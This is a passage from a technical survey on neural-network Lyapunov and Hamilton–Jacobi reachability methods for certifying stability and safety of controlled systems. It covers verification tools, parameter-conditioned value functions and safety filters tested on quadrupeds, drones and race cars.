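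The networks are small so that the solver can handle them. Most have two hidden layers of 30 tanh units and train on 300,000 random points for 20 passes. They use W = tanh(αA), which adds a factor of 1 + W to the right-hand side of the equation. *LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) provides the method as a Python tool for simulation, training and verification. Its example for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system, uses 3,000 labels.

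### Certifying the result

The trained network may not be a Lyapunov function, because its value could rise somewhere along a trajectory. The tool checks for this with dReal, the solver that CARe also uses. Near the equilibrium, the rate of decrease goes to zero, so dReal's numerical tolerance causes it to return spurious counterexamples.

Liu and colleagues therefore certify a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium separately. They split the dynamics into a linear part Ax and a remainder g(x), and find a quadratic function xᵀPx that decreases under the linear part, by solving PA + AᵀP = −Q for a chosen positive definite matrix Q. They then check that the remainder is too weak to cancel this decrease:

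2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r,

where Dg contains the slopes of g and r is slightly below the smallest eigenvalue of Q. In the example, A = −1, g = x³ and Q = 1, so P = ½ and the condition becomes 3x² ≤ r. This certifies |x| up to about 0.57. At x = 0 the left side is zero and the right side is almost 1, so a small tolerance does no harm.

For the rest of the region, dReal checks the network at two levels c₁ < c₂:

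- Wherever the network's value is between c₁ and c₂, it falls at no less than some fixed rate.
- The set below c₁ lies inside the neighbourhood already certified.
- The set below c₂ does not touch the edge of the box.

Together these facts prove that every trajectory starting below c₂ converges to the equilibrium. The program repeats the check with different levels to find the largest c₂ that passes.

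### Why an inequality is easier to certify

The solver only has to prove that the network's value falls along trajectories, not that the network satisfies Zubov's equation. In the example, the uncompressed total A satisfies A'f = −x², and x²/2 approximates A poorly. At x = 0.9, x²/2 is 0.41 instead of 0.83, and it falls at a rate of 0.15 per second instead of the 0.81 that the equation requires. However, x²/2 is still a valid Lyapunov function for |x| ≤ 0.9.

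In *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, Liu made this precise. Suppose a candidate E with E(0) = 0 satisfies

∇E·f + ω ≤ κω, with κ < 1,

at every state in a suitable region. Then E falls at a rate of at least (1 − κ)ω and is a Lyapunov function. If the left side is also at least −κω, then E differs from A by at most a fraction κ. A certificate of stability can therefore tolerate a one-sided error of almost 100%, while an accurate solution needs a small error on both sides. For a two-variable pendulum with a fixed controller, α,β-CROWN proved κ = 0.16% for a network with 100 hidden units in 23 seconds. Reducing κ to 0.0018% took 800 units and 487 seconds.

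The bound has to be relative to ω because the horizon is infinite. In the reachability problem, a residual of ρ causes an error of at most ρτ. Over an infinite horizon, even a small fixed bound on the residual lets the error grow without limit, whereas a relative bound shrinks as the system approaches equilibrium.

In return, the inequality proves nothing about the states outside the certified level set.

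### How much of the region the method certifies

The main classical alternative is the sum-of-squares method, which searches for a polynomial Lyapunov function. It shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, which turns the search into a convex optimisation problem. Liu and colleagues compared their networks with sum-of-squares functions of degree six on three systems with two state variables each, using a 2020 laptop without a graphics processor.

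| System | Region certified: network | Region certified: sum of squares | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, stiffness 1 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 494 s | 973 s |
| Van der Pol, stiffness 3 | 85.1% | 70.9% | 502 s | 442 s |
| Two-machine power system | 82.5% | 18.5% | 473 s | 3,375 s |

The tool's own paper gives network figures within one percentage point of these. The networks' advantage over the sum-of-squares method is largest for the power system, whose dynamics contain sines. The sum-of-squares method had to replace the sines with a polynomial approximation, and raising the degree of its Lyapunov function did not seem to help. The certified levels of the networks were 0.90, 0.64 and 0.74, below the ideal value of 1. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to approximation error and to the small networks that verification requires.

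Larger systems need a different approach, such as splitting the system into smaller parts. On a ten-variable test system, a neural function certified a smaller region than a simple quadratic one. On a box 20 units wide, the tool had not finished checking even the quadratic function for the whole system after 12 hours. When it split the system into five two-variable parts and bounded their effects on each other, it finished in two seconds. The same method certified a 20-variable network of ten Van der Pol oscillators after 7.6 hours of training and 12.9 hours of verification. The oscillators were only weakly coupled, and each responded directly to at most two others.

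### Choosing the control

If the controller is not fixed, the corresponding question is from which states any control could bring the system to the equilibrium. Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train on a version of Zubov's equation that includes the control:

min over u of { ∇W·f(x,u) + (1 − W)·(q(x) + uᵀRu) } = 0,

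where q penalises distance from the equilibrium and the matrix R sets the cost of control effort. The states with W < 1 are exactly those from which some control succeeds.

Labels again take a lot of computation, because each one requires an optimal trajectory. Liu and colleagues compute these trajectories from Pontryagin's conditions, but on a two-variable Van der Pol system their solver succeeded from only about half of 3,000 random starting points. Training on the equation as well as the labels made up for the missing ones. With labels from a square 8 units wide, a network trained on both gave a useful certificate on a square 36 units wide, while a network trained on the labels alone failed to extrapolate. The verified set was much larger than those obtained with quadratic, rational and sum-of-squares functions.

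The same paper shows that a network is sometimes unnecessary. An earlier project had trained a network with 1,545 parameters as a local certificate for an inverted pendulum. Liu and colleagues proved in 10 milliseconds that a quadratic function is a valid certificate at every state. For a chain of six masses, with 12 state variables, a similar proof took less than a second. These proofs assume that the control can be arbitrarily large, which is not true of real motors.

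### Two-stage training with limited controls

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together under limits on the control. Uniform sampling works badly here too, because the region of attraction can be tiny. For a cart that balances a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box.

In the first stage, the program uses gradient steps to find points inside the current estimate of the region and points outside it where the network's value is close to 1. The inside points keep the estimate from collapsing, and the outside points show where it can grow. The training box starts small and expands to contain the trajectories that converge.

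As MPC-guided DeepReach does when it refreshes its labels, the program simulates only a short time T and takes the rest from the network's own value at the end:

W(x) = tanh( a·∫ from 0 to T of |x(t)|ᵖ dt + artanh W(x(T)) ),

where a and p are positive constants. Even T = 0.01 seconds helped in practice. The second stage is a counterexample loop with a gradient search.

The table compares average region volumes over five runs with the best of three earlier methods. "Search" means that a strong gradient search found no counterexample.

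| System (state variables) | Best earlier volume | Two-stage volume | Check passed | Proof time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol (2) | 20.2 | 57.6 | Proof | 3.9 s |
| Double integrator (2) | 130 | 303 | Proof | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, large torque (2) | 488 | 2,947 | Proof | 3.6 s |
| Pendulum, small torque (2) | 306 | 1,169 | Proof | 3.9 s |
| Cart and pole (4) | 0.93 | 306 | Proof | 21 hours |
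| Vertical take-off aircraft (6) | 49.9 | 19,100 | Search | – |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 44.5 | 6.6 million | Search | – |
| Ducted fan (6) | – | 43,100 | Search | – |
| Quadrotor (12) | – | 1.2 billion | Simulation | – |

The ratios in six dimensions are large partly because volume multiplies the increases along all six axes. For the planar quadrotor, the region has about 150,000 times the volume, which corresponds to a factor of about seven along each axis. The earlier methods also worked in discrete time and trained on fixed boxes.

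All the proofs used α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues extended with tighter bounds on the slopes of tanh and sigmoid units. On the two-variable systems, dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours to complete the same proofs, and on the cart and pole it returned no result. The new program also avoids repeating the whole check for each pair of levels. When it finds a counterexample near c₁ or c₂, it moves that level to exclude the state, and the boxes that have already passed remain valid.

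The planar quadrotor, with six variables, was too large for a full proof, and 58 hours of computation proved only that trajectories starting in a smaller set never leave it. On the 12-variable quadrotor, longer searches often still found counterexamples, although more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. If their starts were drawn independently from the set, the binomial formula gives a bound of 0.004% on the fraction of starts that fail to converge, at β = 10⁻¹⁶.

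Both stages were necessary. On the cart and pole and the planar quadrotor, skipping the first stage or replacing the chosen points with random ones produced controllers that failed even the simulation test. Without the second stage, all sampled trajectories converged, but the search found counterexamples.

### The last stretch to the equilibrium

The network of Li and colleagues is not exactly zero at the equilibrium, so their proof excludes the set where the network's value is below c₁. The proof shows that every trajectory enters this small set and stays there, but not that it converges to the equilibrium. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also excludes a small ball from its mixed-integer check and claims only practical stability, meaning that the system ends up close to the equilibrium.

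The controller must also hold the system still at the target. Li and colleagues build this into their controller and found that two earlier methods did not ensure it. One published controller for the double integrator returned 0.37 at the target instead of 0, so the target was not an equilibrium and the stability guarantee did not apply.

Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, removes the gap by construction for systems with a fixed controller. The network N only adjusts a function E₀ that is already known to work near the equilibrium:

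E(x) = E₀(x)·exp(N(x) − N(0)).

The exponential factor is almost 1 close to the equilibrium, so E decreases there whatever the weights are. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the weights, and a solver still has to check that E decreases elsewhere. Liu proved that networks of this form can certify sets that together fill the region of attraction. The construction also covers some systems whose linear part doesn't determine stability, such as x' = −x³, for which the quadratic check fails.

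Liu verified two systems with two state variables. For the power system, α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, while dReal took 1,045 seconds with 48 parallel jobs. For a system whose leading part has no polynomial Lyapunov function, α,β-CROWN took 53 seconds and dReal took 346. On a ten-variable system, about half of the one million random points fell inside the candidate set, and all of these satisfied the condition. Liu presents this as numerical evidence, not as a certificate.

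### Obstacles and disturbances

A system can pass through unsafe states on its way back to equilibrium. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation* (Meng and Liu, 2025) adds a boundary condition on the safe set to Zubov's equation, so that a verified network certifies both safety and stability. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) covers the discrete-time case and labels an initial state 1 if its trajectory enters the unsafe region or diverges. In the one-variable example, if states at or above 0.8 are unsafe, the safe region of attraction shrinks from (−1, 1) to (−1, 0.8).

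This is a reach-avoid problem with a fixed controller and no time limit, so the two fields overlap here. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) studies controllers that steer a system onto a path instead of to a point, and it uses the same recursion as an undiscounted safety value function.

Disturbances bring back the optimisation inside the equation. For the worst disturbance d, Zubov's equation becomes

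max over d of { ∇W·f(x,d) + α·ω(x)·(1 − W) } = 0,

and W < 1 then marks the states from which the system returns whatever the disturbance does. *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) combines this generalised equation with simulated rollouts and policy iteration, which alternates between updating the disturbance policy and updating W.

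## Value functions that take parameters or surroundings as inputs

To train against the worst disturbance, an engineer has to choose a bound on the disturbance, a model of the dynamics and a layout of the obstacles before training starts. All three can change in use, for example when the wind picks up, a motor weakens, or someone moves the shelves in a warehouse. Retraining DeepReach takes minutes to hours, which is too long for a robot that is already moving. Instead, an engineer can train one network over a range of conditions and give it the current ones as inputs.

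### A parameter as a state that never changes

In the pillar example with R = 1, suppose a sideways wind blows at up to w, where w is less than 1. The worst wind reduces the robot's sideways speed to 1 − w. In front of the pillar, with enough time left, the value is

V(x,y,w) = x − (x − |y|)/(2 − w) − 1.

At (2.5, 0) this gives 0.25 in still air and −0.17 for w = 0.5, as before. To learn the function for every w at once, we treat w as a third state variable whose rate of change is zero. The Hamiltonian multiplies each slope of V by the rate of change of its variable, so the slope along w drops out:

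H = −∂V/∂x + (1 − w)·|∂V/∂y| + 0·∂V/∂w.

The equation and the loss keep their form, and the training program simply draws a random w along with each random state.

Each parameter adds only a few hundred weights to DeepReach's network, as any extra state variable would. On a grid with 101 points per axis, adding three parameters multiplies the memory needed by about a million. Because the value function's slope along a parameter w doesn't affect the solution, a grid solver can solve for each value of w separately instead of storing all the solutions at once. But ten values for each of three parameters still require a thousand separate solutions.

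### Parameter-conditioned reachable sets

Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) introduced this extension of DeepReach in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* and tried it on four problems.

| Problem | State variables | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 3 | Evader's turn-rate limit |
| Rocket landing | 6 | Horizontal position of the landing pad |
| Robot near a walking person | 2 | Person's starting position (2), confidence in the person's predicted goal |
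| Three vehicles | 9 | Collision distance for each pair (3) |

Training on Air3D took 75 minutes on one graphics processor, only slightly longer than without the parameter. In the test, the evader's engine fails and its turn-rate limit drops from 5 to 2.5 radians per second. The conditioned function immediately shows that the evader is now inside the BRT, so the evader starts to dodge and narrowly escapes. With the original value function, the evader continues towards its goal, dodges too late and collides.

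When the engine failed, the evader was already in an unsafe state according to the conditioned function, and it escaped only because the engine recovered in time. A state that is safe under one parameter value can be unsafe under another, and looking up the new value after the change does not make the state safe.

Borquez and colleagues showed example trajectories and slices of the BRT but measured no errors, and state that they give no formal guarantees. Later projects use other quantities as inputs. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the approach to driving near people, with parameters for the human's controls and for confidence in the prediction. In *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using DeepReach*, Jeong, Gong and colleagues (2024) use the control limits of a robot's path planner as inputs, so that the robot can trade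 speed against tracking error.

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) use an eight-variable vehicle model and a value function that also takes as inputs the shape of the nearby track boundary, the disturbance strength and a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 2.0. With the same racing controller, lap times differed by only 3.1% across three certificates, including on track shapes absent from training. Lap time reflects how much a filter slows the car, so this comparison does not measure how often a filter labels an unsafe state as safe.

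### When the parameter changes during the manoeuvre

Setting the rate of change to zero assumes that the wind limit keeps its present value for the whole horizon. Suppose the robot at (2.5, 0) measures no wind, but the wind limit then grows by 0.5 per second. The function for w = 0 returns +0.25, but even if the robot steers outwards immediately, its smallest margin is −0.05 and it hits the pillar.

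*From Space to Time* measures how much this matters for a simulated drone that flies between buildings, where the wind strengthens towards the ground. The drone gets a wind measurement four times a second, and its filter acts 40 times a second. The table gives results from 50 runs with random wind fields.

| Wind limit assumed by the filter | Value function from | Runs with a safety violation | Mean closest distance to goals |
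|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the measured level | Grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| Stays at the measured level | DeepReach | 90% | 1.19 |
| Always at its maximum | Grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| Grows at the measured rate | Grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Grows at the measured rate | DeepReach | 34% | 1.02 |

Switching between solutions computed for constant limits failed almost every time, even when the solutions were computed on a grid, so the failures came from assuming a constant limit and not from the neural network. Assuming the maximum limit everywhere was safe, but the drone often never left its starting area.

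The remedy is to give the network the rate r at which the limit grows as an input. During training, the limit at time-to-go τ is d_max − rτ, so it reaches its maximum d_max at τ = 0. By then the drone must be in a refuge, such as the open air above the buildings, where it can stay safe in the strongest wind. In flight, the filter measures the current wind d and its recent growth rate r, and queries the network at τ = (d_max − d)/r. With a wind of 0.3, a maximum of 0.75 and growth of 0.15 per second, the drone has three seconds to reach the refuge.

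According to the same project, errors in the learned function account for most of the gap between 2% and 34%, and many of those violations happened outside the windy areas. On a real drone with six state variables and two rate parameters, the method completed all five flights, while switching between constant limits crashed in four out of five. These flights used artificial wind, which was added to the drone's measured velocity. The method needs the wind to grow no faster than the measured rate. A fully cautious filter would instead use the fastest possible growth, which is the steepest change of wind per metre times the drone's top speed.

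### Mapping a whole obstacle layout to a value function

A furnished room, unlike a wind limit, can't be described by a few numbers. Its value function also can't be found by computing V for each obstacle separately and taking the smallest value. For example, suppose two pillars of half-width 1 overlap, with centers at y = 0.8 and y = −0.8. From (2, 0), the robot can avoid the upper pillar by steering down or the lower one by steering up, each with a margin of 0.4, but it can't avoid both. Steering fully to either side takes it through a pillar, with a smallest margin of −0.4. Driving straight ahead is the best option, but the margin is still −0.2, so a collision is unavoidable from this state.

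A neural operator is a network whose input and output are both functions. *HJRNO* (Li and Chen, 2025) trains one to take the margin function l, stored on a grid of positions, and return the converged value function on the same grid. Its main design uses Fourier layers. Each layer splits its input into waves, multiplies their strengths by learned weights and recombines them, then adds a local term and applies an activation function. One layer can therefore carry information across the whole map, and the same weights work on a finer grid.

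A grid solver computed the training values. Li and Chen trained on 100 to 300 random layouts per problem and tested on 50 more. Air3D has three state variables and the car in the other tests has four. The errors are average relative errors in the value function for the Fourier design and for a transformer-based alternative.

| What varies | Error: Fourier | Error: transformer | Grid solver | Network |
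|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes of both vehicles (Air3D) | 2.8% | 3.7% | 0.05 s | 1–3 ms |
| One obstacle | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.9 s | 3–4 ms |
| Two obstacles | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.0 s | 2–3 ms |
| Indoor rooms | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6 s | 3–5 ms |
| Obstacles that grow with speed | 3.5% | 4.4% | 1.0 s | 2–4 ms |
| Acceleration and curvature limits | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.9 s | 2–5 ms |

On the car problems, the Fourier network's test error was 5 to 23 times its training error, which suggests that a few hundred layouts are too few to train on. The method also needs a grid solver to compute its training data, so it only works for systems that a grid can already handle. It saves time but doesn't extend reachability to systems with more state variables.

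Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, trained a similar operator for a wheeled robot that must reach a refuge within eight seconds. The training set had 250 maps, each with 1 to 16 round obstacles. They compared the operator with a parameter-conditioned DeepReach network whose inputs included the positions and radii of exactly three obstacles. On 30 new three-obstacle maps, the operator missed 1.1% of the states from which the robot could succeed, and DeepReach missed 15%. The states wrongly accepted amounted to 0.2% of the true set's volume for the operator and 0.1% for DeepReach. Unlike DeepReach, the operator was trained on exact solutions. The operator's relative error rose on finer grids, from 3.5% at 64 points per axis to 10.2% at 256.

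### Reading only the nearby obstacles

An operator processes the whole map, although a robot can't hit an obstacle that is too far away to reach. Jang and Xiao derive an exact cutoff distance by capping the margin at a constant c, which changes V to min(V, c) without changing its sign. If the robot's top speed is v and the time horizon is τ, obstacles farther away than vτ + c then have no effect on the value. Their car moves at 0.6 over a one-second horizon with c = 0.2, so the network needs only the obstacles within 0.8. It takes up to six discs, and if there are more, the program merges pairs into larger discs that cover both, which can only lower the value.

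Jang and Xiao retrained several other conditioned networks on the same car problem. One was a parameter-conditioned DeepReach network with the exact terminal condition. Another was the method from *ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025), in which one network turns the robot's observations into the weights of a second network, which computes the safety value. By construction, the predicted safe set excludes the observed obstacles, but a collision can be unavoidable even from a state outside every obstacle.

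The table shows each method's highest collision rate over nine kinds of scene and the share of the true safe set that the method labels safe. The last two columns show results after a level shift that gives every method the same statistical guarantee. The large scenes have 36 discs and 6.5 times the training area.

| Method | Highest collision rate | Four discs | Four discs, shifted | Large scenes, shifted |
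|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Chen | 14.6% | 98.7% | 64.2% | 19.4% |
| Muenprasitivej and Aksaray | 1.2% | 71.7% | 70.9% | 26.6% |
| Derajić and colleagues | 2.7% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 49.6% |
| Parameter-conditioned DeepReach | 0.6% | 97.0% | 88.9% | 65.6% |
| Jang and Xiao | 0% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Li and Chen's operator labelled some unsafe states as safe in every scene, so its safe set was not usable despite the small average error. The comparison somewhat favours Jang and Xiao's method, because they had to convert some of the other methods' inputs, especially for the large scenes, and trained each of those methods only once.

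Their network trains in 5.2 hours. Preparing a new scene then takes at most 10 milliseconds, compared with 53 to 248 milliseconds for a new grid solution. Computing 16,384 values and their slopes takes 2 to 4 milliseconds. Because the network learns from the equation rather than from grid solutions, it also works in higher dimensions. With this network, a ten-variable quadrotor among spheres collided in 0.004% to 0.16% of rollouts, compared with 0.05% to 0.60% with parameter-conditioned DeepReach. In crowded rooms, though, the network labelled only 79% of the reference safe set as safe, because merging produced spheres larger than any in training.

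### NeuroHJR

In *NeuroHJR*, Halder, Majumder and colleagues (2025) also aim for real-time avoidance in cluttered spaces, but their network takes only the robot's two position coordinates as input. The training loss accounts for the obstacles, so a new layout requires retraining. The network has three layers of 128 units and outputs both a value and a velocity command. It is trained on 8,000 random points and 5,000 more near the obstacles.

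In simulations with ten round obstacles, the robot reached its goal in 25% less time than with a conventional reachability controller, on paths about 3% shorter. Halder and colleagues do not report the value function's error or how often it labels unsafe states as safe. This problem would be a weak test of either, because the robot can immediately move in any direction and faces no disturbance, so it can always stop and stay safe from any state outside the obstacles. Their stationary equation also leaves out the margin. With velocities limited to 1 in each direction, the equation is −|∂V/∂x| − |∂V/∂y| = 0, which only a constant function satisfies, so any useful shape in the learned values must come from the other parts of the loss.

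### Guarantees across conditions

A level shift computed for one parameter value may be too small for another. Suppose a network for the windy pillar problem returns values that are too high by 0.2w. In still air the network is exact, so rollouts give δ = 0. At w = 0.5 its values are 0.1 too high, so it labels states on the centreline as safe from x = 2.7 onwards, although the true safe set begins at x = 3.

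Sampling the parameters along with the states gives a single shift for the whole range, but the guarantee then holds only on average over the parameters. If at most 0.1% of all sampled combinations fail, up to about 10% of the states labelled safe could still fail in the windiest 1% of conditions. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray computed such a shift from 15,000 random pairs of a map and a starting state, bounding the violation rate at 0.5%. On 4,000 new maps, with one rollout each, the robot missed its deadline twice and never collided. The bound would still hold if every starting state failed on one map in 200.

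They therefore certify each new map separately while the robot is running, using 7,652 fresh rollouts, and keep the average shift as a fallback. To account for disturbances, they reduce each rollout's clearance by the farthest the disturbance could have pushed the robot, about half a metre after eight seconds. Prediction and certification together took 0.33 seconds, compared with 0.97 for a grid solution. The certified sets contained 78% of the true set and no state outside it. To save time, the check on each map allows a violation rate of 5%, ten times the rate allowed by the average guarantee.

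Because the parameters are states, a formal proof of a residual bound like CARe's can cover every constant parameter value in the verified range instead of averaging over them. But each parameter adds a dimension to the region that the solver must search, and CARe's system had only two state variables.

These guarantees don't cover conditions outside the range the engineer sampled or verified. Jang and Xiao's program checks at run time whether the nearby obstacles lie within the trained ranges, which takes about a millisecond for 1,024 queries on a graphics processor. It flags all 784 false safe labels mentioned earlier. When a query is flagged, the robot needs another source of safe values. One sound choice is l − vτ, which is positive only if the robot could not reach an obstacle even at top speed. In the large scenes, however, it covers just 16% of the safe set.

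## Safety filters on robots and vehicles

A safety filter on a moving robot has a few hundredths of a second to check each command, and a learned value function is fast enough to meet that limit. On Feng and colleagues' simulated race car, computing a safe control from the network took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 39 for predictive control.

At every control step, the program

1. estimates the state from sensors such as lidar, GPS or motion-capture cameras;
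2. evaluates Vθ at that state, and usually its gradient as well;
3. compares the value with the level shift δ;
4. passes on the task controller's command if the value is high enough, and otherwise replaces or adjusts it.

### Switching and blending

A switching filter applies the induced policy once Vθ falls to the threshold. A blending filter acts earlier and more gently. At each step it looks for the control u that

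minimises |u − u_task|² subject to ∇V·f(x,u) ≥ −γV,

where u_task is the task controller's command and γ sets the permitted rate of fall. This form assumes a horizon long enough that V has stopped changing. Far from danger, V is large and almost any command satisfies the constraint. If the control enters the dynamics linearly, the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve very quickly. Dallas and colleagues report about 3 milliseconds per step on a car with eight state variables. Their network also takes γ as an input, so an engineer can tune the filter without retraining.

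In the pillar example with R = 1, suppose the task controller drives straight ahead, just to the left of the centreline. V then changes at the rate (u − 1)/2, so the constraint becomes u ≥ 1 − 2γV. With γ = 1, the blending filter starts steering at x = 3, where V = 0.5. It commands half the full sideways speed when V = 0.25, and the robot clears the corner by 0.07. A filter that switches at V = 0 doesn't start steering until x = 2, and the robot grazes the corner, as before. With γ = 5, the blending filter starts steering at x = 2.2, so a large γ makes it behave much like a switch.

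Errors in the gradient can make either filter chatter. In the pillar example, the sign of the sideways slope determines whether the induced policy steers full left or full right. Where the learned slope is close to zero, a tiny error reverses the command. This is why the robot in the earlier ripple example got stuck in front of the pillar.

Blending makes these jumps smaller but does not remove them. At V = 0.4 with γ = 1, the correct slope of 0.5 requires u ≥ 0.2. If the network returns −0.5, the constraint becomes u ≤ −0.2, so the command jumps between 0.2 and −0.2 instead of between 1 and −1. If the network returns 0.05, the constraint becomes u ≥ 2, which exceeds the robot's top speed, so the problem has no solution. Some filters therefore add a slack variable, which allows violations of the constraint but penalizes them heavily.

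Other filters avoid the gradient. The one in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* predicts the next state for each of a batch of candidate commands under the learned disturbance. It keeps the commands after which the value is still high enough and picks the one closest to the task controller's command. If none qualifies, a learned fallback policy takes over. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network that takes the state, the command and the disturbance as inputs, so its filter needs no model of the dynamics at run time.

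### A quadruped filter that reads lidar

*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) describes a filter for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The filter adjusts only the robot's forward speed and turn rate, and a separate walking controller moves the legs. The model therefore has three state variables, two for position and one for heading, and the same filter can work with different walking controllers.

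The network takes these three variables as input, along with a lidar scan of 100 distances and bounds on the disturbance in position and heading. It learned values and slopes from grid solutions for 1,000 random obstacle layouts.

The disturbance covers everything that the simple model leaves out, such as slipping feet. To estimate it, the program calculates where the robot should have moved over the past two seconds and divides the difference between that position and the actual one by two seconds. It collects these estimates for another two seconds, discards the extremes, and sets the disturbance bound at the mean plus two standard deviations. When the robot slips, the bound rises and the filter intervenes earlier.

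In the hardware trials, the robot walked through a maze of walls and round obstacles. In half of the runs, an oil-soaked tarp covered the floor just before the first obstacle. The table shows the number of collisions in ten runs.

| Task controller | Normal floor: no filter | Normal floor: filter | Slippery floor: no filter | Slippery floor: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy for steering and walking | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
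| Planner, learned gait | 5 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| No obstacle avoidance, learned gait | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Planner, model-based gait | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| No obstacle avoidance, model-based gait | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

In total, the filter reduced collisions from 31 to 1 in 50 runs on the normal floor and from 48 to 9 on the slippery one. Three filtered runs ran out of time without a collision. An earlier filter, designed specifically for the first controller in the table, had one collision on the normal floor and eight on the slippery one.

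In simulations with varying friction and payload, removing the disturbance estimate raised the collision rate from 0% to 22% for the planner with the learned gait, and from 8% to 79% for the controller with the same gait but no obstacle avoidance.

The filter also uses a level shift of 0.49 metres, which Lin and colleagues computed by comparing the network with grid solutions it had not trained on. In simulation with the first controller, this shift cut collisions from 19% to 9%. But it also increased the filter's interventions from 28% to 59% of the time and reduced the average speed from 1.7 to 1.2 metres per second.

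In narrow indoor spaces, Lin and colleagues turned off the level shift. In a corridor less than 98 centimetres wide, no position is more than 49 centimetres from a wall, so even an exact value function would never exceed the threshold. They also discarded all lidar readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot, because the training layouts contained no walls. The robot got through these spaces, but with no level shift to correct for the network's errors.

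### Trials on cars

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* trains a filter for racing cars that takes as input a 128-by-128-pixel image of the track, centred on the car. In simulation, at average speeds above 9 metres per second, the car with the filter had no collisions in 50 runs on the training tracks or in 50 on new ones. Without the filter, it collided in 56% of runs on the training tracks and 48% on the new ones.

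The hardware trial used a small remote-controlled car on a track that was not in the network's training data. With the filter, the car completed ten laps without a collision and averaged 1.07 metres per second. Under the task controller alone, it collided three times in the first lap.

This trial was much less demanding than the simulations because the car could not exceed 1.5 metres per second, and below that speed the model uses simplified equations without sideways tyre slip. The trial is evidence that the steering and image processing work, but not that the model's predictions are right for a car sliding through a bend at 9 metres per second.

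Dallas and colleagues tested their filter at higher speeds, with a human driver in an electric car that has a motor at each wheel. The driver tried to race around an oval track marked out on a large paved area, and the filter adjusted the steering and torque. The car slowed from 13.5 metres per second on the straights to 9.7 as it entered the turns, and it stayed within the track edges. Near the edges, the filter changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 radians. They do not give the number of runs. For comparison, they simulated the driver's own commands in one turn without the filter, and the simulated car left the track.

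Feng and colleagues tested their blending filter on a simulated race car with seven state variables. All 30 runs began inside the set they had verified by sampling. The car crashed every time under the task controller alone, after 36 metres on average, but drove for the full 25 seconds without a collision when the filter was added. The closest hardware evidence for this training method comes from Teoh and colleagues, who flew real quadrotors using MADR, its extension to games.

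### Simulating the fallback at run time

A gameplay filter does not rely on the learned value at all. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, train a fallback policy and an adversary against each other in simulation. Before the robot carries out a command, the filter simulates what would follow:

1. The simulated robot applies the task controller's command for one step.
2. It then follows the fallback policy while the adversary pushes it as harmfully as it can.
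3. If the robot reaches a stable stance without falling, the filter allows the command. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

Because a simulation can take longer than one control step, the filter decides for several steps at a time and runs the next simulation during those steps.

The gameplay filter grew out of *ISAACS* (2022), which also checked a fallback before allowing a command but had to account for every possible disturbance. That check was so cautious that it intervened five times as often as a filter based on the exact value function. A gameplay filter simulates only one trajectory, against a learned adversary, on the principle that a policy that beats the worst opponent beats all others. The check can be too optimistic if the learned adversary is not the worst one. *MAGICS* (2024), a later method for training such adversaries, guarantees only local convergence, so a more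 harmful opponent may still exist.

The stable stance matters because a robot can hold it indefinitely. A simulation that only checks for falls can end while the robot is still upright but can no longer avoid falling. When Nguyen and colleagues shortened the simulated horizon, the version that required the stable stance stayed safe in every simulated run, though it intervened more often. At short horizons, the version that checked only for falls did worse than no filter at all.

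Tests of the method used two four-legged robots with 36 state variables and no reduced model. During training, the adversary could push the torso with up to 50 newtons. In the trials, people tugged the first robot, a Ghost Robotics Spirit, with a rope. In separate runs, it crossed uneven ground that was not included in training. The comparison filter used the learned value directly.

| Spirit trials | Gameplay filter | Value-based filter | No filter |
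|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a fall, tugging | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Weakest tug that caused a fall | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |
| Runs without a fall, uneven ground | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The gameplay filter failed only when tugs on the robot exceeded the 50 newtons the filter was designed for, while the value-based filter also failed below that limit. On uneven ground, the value-based filter was no better than using no filter. The robot took 41 seconds to reach the goal there with the gameplay filter, compared with 16 seconds without a filter. Nguyen and colleagues caution that nobody can repeat a tug exactly, so these comparisons are rough.

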